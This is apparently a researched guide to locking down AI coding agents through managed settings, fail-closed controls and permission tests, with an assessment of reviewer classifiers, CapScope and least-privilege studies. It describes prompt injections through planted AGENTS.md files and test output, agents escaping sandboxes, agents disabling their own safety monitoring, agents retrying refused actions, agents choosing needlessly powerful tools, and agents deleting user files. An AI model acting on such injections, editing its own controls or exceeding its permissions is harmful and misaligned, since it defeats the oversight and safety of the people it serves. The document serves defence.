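An empty `managed-mcp.json` already blocks the connectors that Claude Code fetches, but the connector switch keeps them off if someone later removes that file. Administrators should also leave `allowAllClaudeAiMcps` unset and turn off the desktop app's connectors in the organization's settings on claude.ai.

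According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, setting `strictKnownMarketplaces` to an empty list locks down plugins completely, while omitting the setting leaves them unrestricted. Anyone who installed plugins earlier still has to disable them.

The configuration has no entry for computer use, which is off by default in the terminal version, so a developer can leave it off.

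### Equivalents in GitHub Copilot and VS Code

Copilot's command-line tool, its desktop app and VS Code can all read settings from one managed file, although some settings work only in certain programs. The table shows what GitHub described in November 2026.

| Capability | Setting | What it leaves |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Commands outside the sandbox | In `sandbox`, set `enabled` and `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowBypass` to false | Some types of VS Code session |
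| Network access for commands | In `sandbox.userPolicy.network`, set `allowOutbound` to false | Connections from programs outside the sandbox |
| MCP servers | `allowedMcpServers` with an empty list | Copilot's built-in servers |
| Plugins | `strictKnownMarketplaces` with an empty list | Installed plugins, which `enabledPlugins` can turn off by name |
| Computer use | `features.computerUse` set to false | Programs other than the command-line tool and the Copilot app |
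| Remote control | `remoteControl` with the mode "disabled" | The user's sessions on other devices |

GitHub's list has no separate setting for web search, browser use or app connectors. Permission rules can block named sites, for example with the deny rule `Domain(*.unapproved.example)`.

VS Code applies the sandbox settings and detailed permission rules only to Copilot sessions that use Agent Host, one of the ways it can run an agent. The ban on bypassing approvals applies more widely in VS Code and turns off the setting that automatically approves every tool call. A company that relies on the sandbox should check whether its developers' sessions use Agent Host.

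In Copilot's cloud sessions, the server lists cover servers in user and repository settings, but not those a repository defines in a custom agent profile. GitHub's remedy is to make sure the cloud firewall doesn't allow the domains that profile-defined servers need to start.

If a task does need a local server, setting `sandboxMcpServers` to true in Copilot forces local servers into the sandbox, so the server can run without the developer's full access.

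### Exceptions that are easy to end

Suppose a team with the Claude Code configuration above needs a documentation server for two weeks. The administrator can leave `managed-mcp.json` empty and list the server under `managedMcpServers`, which adds remote servers to whatever else the company permits. When the administrator removes the entry, interactive sessions disconnect as soon as they read the new settings, but a non-interactive run stays connected until it ends. The server must use an encrypted address, and versions of Claude Code before 2.1.259 ignore `managedMcpServers`.

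To allow network access to one more package source, an administrator can list it under `allowedDomains` in a separate file in the `managed-settings.d` folder. Claude Code combines the lists from all the files in that folder with the list in the main settings file. Deleting the separate file ends the exception, and the company's device management software could do this on a set date.

This method can add permitted items to a list but can't remove a denied one. To give a developer web search for a day, the administrator has to edit the file that contains the `WebSearch` rule and remember to restore it afterward.

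### How settings combine

Several people may write settings for the same agent, and each product combines them differently, so a restriction that looks complete in one file can be missing from the combined settings.

Claude Code merges a company's MCP server allowlist with the developer's own, so developers can add servers unless `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` is true. Anthropic warns that the similarly named `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` doesn't stop developers from adding servers, because it affects only permission rules. Denylists always merge, which is harmless because developers can only add restrictions.

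Copilot is stricter in the same case. It allows a server only if that server is on every allowlist that applies, so adding a list can only reduce the number of servers it allows.

Claude Code also merges the sandbox's lists of writable folders, so a developer can give commands write access to more of the disk than the company intended. It reads the files in `managed-settings.d` alphabetically, and if several files set the same single-value setting, it uses the value from the last one. For example, if one team's `10-security.json` sets `failIfUnavailable` to true and another team's `90-tools.json` sets it to false, the result is false.

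In Codex, administrators can give each group of users its own cloud-managed requirements, but a user gets only the first policy that matches. Suppose a company has these two policies, in this order:

| Policy | Sandbox mode | Web search | MCP servers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Contractors | Read-only | Not set | Not set |
| All developers | Read-only or workspace-write | Disabled | None |

A contractor who is in both groups gets the read-only sandbox but no restrictions on search or servers, because OpenAI doesn't add the missing restrictions from the second policy. Contractors therefore have more access to search and servers than everyone else. To prevent this, each policy has to repeat every restriction that should apply to its group.

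A requirements file on the machine can also fill these gaps, because Codex does combine different sources. Cloud-managed requirements come first, then macOS device-management settings, then the local file. A later source can set a field that earlier ones leave unset, but it can't override a field they have set. For example, if the cloud policy allows three servers, an empty server list in the local file has no effect.

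Copilot has a similar problem with team settings. If a company lets teams override its sandbox settings, a team's version replaces the whole group, so a team that sets only `enabled` would drop the company's ban on bypassing the sandbox.

Allowlists do not always apply to built-in servers. In Claude Code, the exempt servers include Claude in Chrome and the server that connects to a code editor. An administrator who permits only one documentation server may not realize that the agent can also operate the user's browser. The denylist does apply to built-in servers, so a `deniedMcpServers` entry for `claude-in-chrome` blocks Claude in Chrome. Copilot exempts its built-in servers, including the one for GitHub, from its allowlist, and no deny rule can block them. The company has to limit what the user's GitHub account can access instead.

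An update can change these rules without any change to the company's files. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked the servers in `managed-mcp.json` against the allowlist, so some administrators may have used the allowlist to keep a few of them off. Newer versions skip that check for most of these servers, so any of those that the allowlist had blocked start loading after the update without a prompt or notice. To keep them off, an administrator has to add them to the denylist.

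### Controls that fail open

When a control breaks, it can fail open, which lets the action proceed, or fail closed, which blocks it. Developers notice when a control fails closed because their work stops, but one that fails open may go unnoticed for months. The table lists four cases and their remedies.

| Product | What goes wrong | What happens by default | Remedy |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | The sandbox can't start | A warning appears, and commands run without the sandbox | Set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true |
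| Claude Code | It can't fetch the company's settings from Anthropic | It starts with saved settings or none | Set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to true |
| Codex | It can't fetch cloud-managed requirements and has no valid saved copy | It starts without them, according to OpenAI's June documentation | Put the same requirements in a local system file |
| Copilot's command-line tool | The computer doesn't support the sandbox that GitHub's servers require | Copilot may run without it | Set both `enabled` and `failIfUnavailable` to true |

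The first case can easily arise on Linux, where Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy prevents one of them, bubblewrap, from working. In May 2026, Anthropic still described native Windows support as planned. A company could therefore set `"enabled": true` on every computer and have a working sandbox only on the Macs.

Codex's behaviour appears to have changed without a matching change in the documentation. In June 2026, OpenAI still described a "best-effort" process in which Codex looks for a valid saved copy of the requirements, then tries to fetch them, and continues without them if both fail. But a code change in February had already made the command-line tool fail closed, and the component behind the other versions was to follow. According to comments in the code, Codex refuses to load its configuration when a Business or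 Enterprise account's requirements are unavailable.

Based on the code, a current command-line version probably fails closed. It is less certain that the desktop app and editor extension do. A local copy of `requirements.toml` protects users in either case, because Codex can read it without a network connection.

If a setting that makes a program wait for the company's policy is delivered by the server, a new machine won't have it the first time the program starts. GitHub therefore advises companies to deliver Copilot's version of `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` through device management or a local file. The same reasoning applies to Claude Code.

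GitHub also made one control fail closed. If an administrator misspells the value that bans users from bypassing approvals, Copilot's command-line tool applies the ban anyway, rather than ignoring the unknown value and letting users skip approvals.

### Why the agent must not edit its own configuration

An agent that can change its own settings can undo every restriction in them. It normally runs under the developer's account, which owns the developer's personal settings files. Claude Code also reloads most settings as soon as a file changes, so an edit could take effect in the same session.

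In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that relied on this weakness. The company found a malicious `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. Coding agents read files with this name for instructions about a project. An agent working in that folder followed the file's instructions and tried to install a known malicious npm package, which Forever Security's software blocked before any code ran. The instructions make an agent rewrite its own configuration. An attacker can then run code on the machine or take over the user's account with a stolen login token.

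A website can save a file in the Downloads folder without a click and can choose the file's name. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file triggers no such check. Forever Security reproduced the attack on Claude Code and Codex. For the Codex test, it used the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine. These results are good evidence that a website could carry out the whole attack, but they don't show how the customer's file arrived, and nobody at the company knew.

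The report is less clear about how many people are at risk. It states that about half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. A separate introduction for security leaders makes a much weaker claim, that half of the companies have employees who use such assistants at all. Neither gives the number of customers.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow the instructions in their folder. That is reasonable for the instruction file, but an agent can follow a project's instructions without permission to rewrite security settings, so administrators can block that step. With the configurations above, the agent could edit a personal settings file at most, and the limits in the system files would still apply. The offline sandbox would also have blocked the package download. Developers can avoid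 the risk from planted files by starting agents only in project folders and setting the browser to ask before it saves a download.

The danger extends beyond settings files. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found that agents in four coding tools could usually get around the sandbox by writing something that a trusted program outside it would later run or load. In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

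The files to protect therefore include anything that decides what runs outside the sandbox:

- **Settings files.** Requirements belong in system folders that only an administrator can change. On Windows, Codex's `managed_config.toml` is in the user's own folder, so restrictions that matter should go in `requirements.toml`, which is not.
- **Hook scripts.** Codex enforces a company's list of hooks but doesn't distribute or install the scripts. If the agent can edit a script, it can change what the hook does without touching the list.
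- **Folders that load automatically.** These include Claude Code's personal skills folder, which can contain plugins, and an editor's task files.
- **Shell startup files and program folders.** Anthropic warns that write access to these can let code run later with more access than the sandbox allows.

In Claude Code, a deny rule such as `Edit(/.claude/**)` blocks changes through the file tools and, when the sandbox is on, through shell commands. Claude Code can also run a hook whenever it detects a change to its settings. A company could use the hook to record who or what changed them, but the record wouldn't prevent the change.

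The agent must also be unable to use administrator rights. If a developer's account can run administrator commands without a password, an agent that gets outside the sandbox can edit the system files too.

### Testing that a feature is off

A settings file shows only what someone intended, and the model may be wrong about what it can access. The best way to test the configurations above is to try each forbidden action and check that it fails.

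| Feature | What to try | Result if the restriction works |
| :- | :- | :- |
| MCP servers in Claude Code | `claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp` | An error says that enterprise configuration has exclusive control over MCP servers |
| Browser use in Claude Code | `claude --chrome` | Claude Code exits and names the setting that would allow it |
| Web search in Codex | `codex --search` | Codex keeps search disabled and notifies the user |
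| Full access in Codex | `codex --sandbox danger-full-access` | Codex falls back to a permitted sandbox mode and notifies the user |
| Computer use in Codex | Set `computer_use` to true in the personal configuration | Codex rejects the change |
| The sandbox in Copilot's command-line tool | `/sandbox disable` | The sandbox stays on |

The address in the first test doesn't have to lead to a real server, because Claude Code refuses the command before it contacts anything. This test is more informative than `claude mcp list`, which shows an empty list if Claude Code has read an empty `managed-mcp.json`, but also if it hasn't read the file and the user never had any servers. To use the list as a test, an administrator can add a server before deploying the file, then check that the server disappears. The list command also reports whether Claude Code failed to parse the file.

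A test of network access needs a comparison, since a request can fail because the site is down:

1. Run `curl https://example.com` in an ordinary terminal. It should return a web page.
2. Ask the agent to run the same command, and read the command's output instead of the model's summary. The request should fail.
3. Put the request in the project's test script and have the agent run the tests. It should fail again, which confirms that the limit also covers programs that a command starts.

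For Codex, a developer can do the second step without a model. The `codex sandbox` command, described in *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), runs a chosen command inside the sandbox, so the developer can try a request directly. A test in a normal session is still worthwhile because it also covers the approval settings.

A company has to repeat these tests in every program its developers use, because connectors may still be on in the desktop app even if Claude Code's terminal version refuses a server. It should also repeat them after updates, since Claude Code's treatment of managed servers changed between versions.

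To test whether a control fails closed, an administrator has to break something it depends on. On a spare Linux machine, an administrator can uninstall bubblewrap, start Claude Code and ask it to run a harmless command. If the command runs, `failIfUnavailable` isn't in effect. For Codex, the administrator can use a firewall to block the service that supplies its requirements, sign in on a machine with no saved copy of them, and try to turn on a feature that the policy forbids. If the machine has a local `requirements.toml`, Codex should either refuse to start or keep the feature off.

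## Does restricting access work, and what does it cost?

In published tests, the best restrictions stopped most attacks while agents still finished most of their work. They also blocked some legitimate actions and slowed tasks. In everyday use, many people switch them off.

How well access restrictions work depends largely on who or what decides whether to allow each request. A person knows what they meant to authorize, but may stop reading the approval prompts. A reviewing model can take the context of every request into account, but some of its decisions are wrong. A fixed rule gives consistent results that persuasion can't change, but it allows a permitted action whether that action serves the user or an attacker.

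### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Task completion is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes. The false denial rate is the share of legitimate actions that a control blocks. The table shows invented results for four controls, each facing 100 attacks and 100 legitimate tasks.

| Control | Attack success rate | False denial rate | Task completion |
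| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 40% | 0% | 95% |
| Looser rule | 5% | 1% | 92% |
| Strict rule | 2% | 20% | 45% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The control that refuses everything is the best if attack success is the only measure. The strict rule comes second, but it stops only three more attacks than the looser rule and lets the agent complete 47 fewer tasks.

Even a low false denial rate makes a wrong refusal likely over a long enough task. If a control wrongly refuses 1% of actions at random, a task with 50 actions has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong refusal. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a control works if the attacks would have failed without it, so a test should report the attack success rate both with and without the control.

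### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither figure shows how many of those approvals were wrong. Most requests in a coding session are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. If one of 100 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99. A user who approved 93 might have refused seven harmless requests and approved the dangerous one.

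Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, so that it could count mistaken approvals. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews requests, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the model alone.

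The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own files. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Still, the gap is so large that the model is probably the better reviewer of routine prompts. People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

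### Automatic review in Codex

Codex can send approval requests to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process as of May 2026:

1. The main agent works inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond it.
2. The reviewer reads the exact request and a short transcript, which includes the user's messages and relevant tool output but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.
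3. The reviewer approves or refuses the request and gives a reason.
4. After a refusal, the main agent has to find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround.

The agent's turn ends if the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The reviewer also handles tool calls that need approval and requests to open new websites, but requests to access an application through computer use still go to the user. According to OpenAI, the reviewer refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has authorized them clearly enough and no deny rule matches. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

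*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

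In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test included other attacks, such as destructive deletions, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This suggests a false denial rate of about 0.9%, though users may have been wrong to approve some of the requests the reviewer refused.

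### Automatic review in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode scans tool results for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning before the main model reads them. A classifier also reviews actions before they run, except for file edits inside the project and calls to tools that can't change anything.

Unlike Codex's reviewer, the classifier receives no tool output, so injected text in a web page or file can't reach it directly. Anthropic also removes the main agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to approve something harmful. The classifier first applies a fast filter that tends to block, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flagged. The table shows the error rates Anthropic published in March 2026.

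| Test | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false denials but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 10% to about 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

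Error rates can be much higher when the limits of the user's request are unclear. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment that placed authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones (19.8%). These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the experiment was designed to find the classifier's weak points.

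Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it. Across all of Apollo's cases, including some that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in July 2026, using 72 scenarios with 10 attempts each. The table shows the attack success rates.

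| Model | With automatic review | With approvals turned off |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack unaided, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. In Codex, the attack success rate was about 70% lower with automatic review than with approvals turned off. Turning approvals off also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of the difference. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

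### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

A fixed rule can block an attack without detecting it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) introduces CapScope, a system that gives each agent in a team its own permissions.

In the CapScope example, a developer asks a coordinating agent to fix failing tests in a login module. The coordinator has one agent, the runner, run the tests and another, the patcher, edit the code. An attacker has planted text in the test output claiming that a signing key has changed and should be replaced. The replacement would let the attacker forge logins. The key is in an ordinary source file, so a list of forbidden files and commands would not protect it. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow edits to source files, because the patcher needs to make them. CapScope gives write access only to the patcher, so the runner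 can read the planted text but can't act on it.

The system works in four steps:

1. A model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files the task needs to read or change and which commands it needs to run.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the whole task.
3. When the coordinator delegates work, it proposes permissions for the other agent. Ordinary code removes any that exceed the limit.
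4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent making it.

Each permission in CapScope is a pair (*e*, *φ*). The effect *e* is reading, writing or executing, and *φ* is a test that the call's arguments must pass, such as whether a path is inside `src/`. A call runs only if the agent has a permission for that effect and the arguments pass its test. An agent with permission (*e*, *φ*) can delegate a narrower permission, (*e*, *φ′*), if everything that passes *φ′* also passes *φ*. Delegation can therefore narrow access from `src/` to `src/parser.py`, but can't widen it again. CapScope checks each part of a combined command separately, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't cover another command joined to it.

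Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug, such as an off-by-one error in a date range or a wrong fee comparison. They planted instructions in five places: a README, an `AGENTS.md` file, a skill, a source comment and test output. The instructions were to run a project utility or write to a project file, actions that could be legitimate in another task but were not part of the repair. A marker on the disk showed whether the attack had succeeded.

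The evaluation compared CapScope with three alternatives, using the same model (qwen3.5-flash) and the same team of four agents throughout. Three trials of each combination gave 300 runs, 75 for each method.

| Method | Successful attacks | Completed repairs | Mean time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
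| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary project operations. CapScope completed as many repairs as the single task policy and allowed 30 fewer attacks, which is strong evidence for separating permissions, at least on tasks like these. Agents under CapScope were still misled into requesting the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, which loads automatically.

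Seven of CapScope's repairs failed. Two failed because the initial prediction left out write access that the patcher needed. In two others, the runner suggested the correct edit but the coordinator didn't pass it to the patcher. The last three passed their tests but ran out of time.

Much of the extra time probably came from agents repeating requests that CapScope had refused, which they did in 27 of the 34 runs where an agent attempted the attack. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean; the median was 208 seconds. A user watching the session could have ended the repeated attempts sooner.

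CapScope doesn't keep data confidential. Search commands such as `grep` may read files outside an agent's permitted folders, and `pytest` runs the project's own code, so the agents still need a sandbox.

### Stricter audits block more legitimate work

Shavit's system has a model write a plan from the user's request, then checks each tool call against that plan. The table shows how its results changed with different rules.

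| Rules | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 45.7% | 0% |
| Allow only tools in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Also check the arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| Also check the order of calls | 2.0% | 31.1% |
| Check tools and arguments, but exempt lookups of the user's own data | 4.3% | 8.8% |

An attack counts as stopped in this table if the system catches the step that would do the damage. The earlier 3.3% for the full system is higher because there the system had to catch the first hostile call, which might only be a lookup.

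The order check reduces attack success by about two percentage points but nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call. The last row is a better compromise for most work, although about a quarter of harmless tasks still had a call flagged for review. When a reasoning model reviewed the flagged calls, it cleared 7 of 28 harmless ones and none of 226 harmful ones, and each review took about 3.6 seconds. In this test, using a model to review only the calls flagged by fixed rules therefore reduced false alarms without letting more attacks through.

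Attack success has to be reported alongside task completion because a defence can lower both. In published results on the same tasks, a classifier that looks for injected text reduced attack success to 7.9%, but it also reduced task completion from 67.1% to 42.1%. The tool filter described earlier had lower attack success than the classifier and higher task completion, at 69.7%.

### Do agents choose the weaker tool on their own?

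External limits would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could complete the task, three with low privileges and three with high. The low-privilege tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent tried them.

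In one scenario, the user asked the agent to raise a limit on a service in a test environment. The agent immediately used an administrator override that skips validation, although three tools limited to the test environment could have made the change.

Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns, before trying all the low-privilege ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this behavior more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

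Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools helped, but less so once those tools had failed. Training on similar scenarios helped more, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% and leaving two smaller models at 39.7% and 18.9%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their previous scores on general tests. The training used the same pattern of temporary errors as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

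Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their unnecessary use of high-privilege tools. The training greatly reduced harmful behaviour in two models, but the rate of unnecessary high-privilege use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Choosing an unnecessarily powerful tool for a legitimate task is a different problem from agreeing to a harmful task. If a task doesn't need a high-privilege tool, removing the tool is more dependable than telling the model not to use it.

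### Access that expands and expires

Under the elastic least privilege proposal from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more within limits set by its owner. Extra permissions expire automatically. In their example, reading access lasts up to 60 minutes and writing access up to 20. While the agent holds extra permissions, it spends a budget at the rate

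*ρ* = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*).

Here *w* is the power of each permission, such as 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor *h* rises with repeated requests, and *s* is the multiplier, described earlier, for approaching a forbidden combination.

The agent sees the prices before it chooses an action. In a simulated build repair, it reads the code first, requests write access only when it knows the fix, and gives up both permissions six minutes later. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 for requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

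In a simulated attack, an injected instruction leads the agent to gain read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The agent can't publish their contents because write access to a public repository would complete a forbidden combination.

The budget also limits how much extra access an agent can hold, whatever the model does. In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at five a minute, so an agent can spend at most 900 units in an hour unless its owner adds more. Even with no multipliers, that is enough to hold only five write permissions for the whole hour.

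A small budget stops legitimate work, but raising it leaves little protection against attacks. An attacker could drain the budget to block the user's tasks. Forbidding certain combinations also prevents some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception. As with short-lived tokens, a time limit may not prevent harm, because a secret can leak in seconds.

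The simulations don't show whether models would respond to the prices, and Yang and colleagues' results with instructions give some reason for doubt.

### Unpredictable needs, slower work and disabled controls

It is hard to predict what a task will need. In Shavit's results, the plans left out at least one necessary tool in about 15% of harmless tasks, even though the tasks were short. The needs of large codebase changes would probably be harder to predict than those of these tasks or CapScope's small repairs. Letting the user approve one missing permission at a time would help, but would bring back some of the approval prompts.

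Restrictions can also slow work down. CapScope more than doubled the mean time per repair. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, but these users may already have been more productive.

Isolation can also make monitoring harder. According to Anthropic, companies' security software can't inspect activity inside the virtual machine that Claude Cowork uses. Administrators can export records afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring.

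The most serious objection to restricting access is that users turn off controls they find frustrating. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 43% of active terminal users had a rule that allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with `python`. In a discussion of its code-review agent, OpenAI warns that users will bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

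Turning controls off can let an agent delete a user's files. Willison (2026) quotes a July statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. In the most common case, Codex had full access without a sandbox or automatic review, and the model tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one but deleted the real one by mistake. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder would probably have prevented this. The statement doesn't show how often such deletions happen.

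A sandbox can also make users less likely to turn controls off, because the harness can skip permission prompts for actions that the sandbox already confines. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. OpenAI recommends small exceptions if routine work still causes too many reviews, such as one extra writable folder or the exact command `cargo test`, rather than broad ones such as permission for all Python commands.

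This reply is strongest for shell commands. A user with many app connectors may still get frequent prompts. Users also have to adjust the sandbox whenever a task needs something new.

### What the tests leave out

The tests of CapScope, Shavit's audit and tool choice used simulated tools or small local projects. None involved real email, cloud services or company data, so they show whether an action would have run but not how much damage it would have done.

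Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, but only those its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work or grading errors.

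Most test sessions were also short, with only a few tool calls in Shavit's benchmark and at most 15 minutes for each CapScope run. An agent that works for hours can read more hostile text, and its user may see many more prompts.

Few of the tests included adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their approach when it blocks them. On one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Shavit tested no attacks designed to defeat the audit, and Trajectory Labs' attackers had tuned their attacks on a model that was not in the test.

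An attacker may be able to mislead a reviewing model. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Codex's reviewer into approving commands. A fixed rule can't be misled, but an attacker can look for harmful actions that the rule permits. In CapScope's example, planted text that reached the patcher could have included an instruction to replace the signing key, and the patcher already had permission to edit that file.
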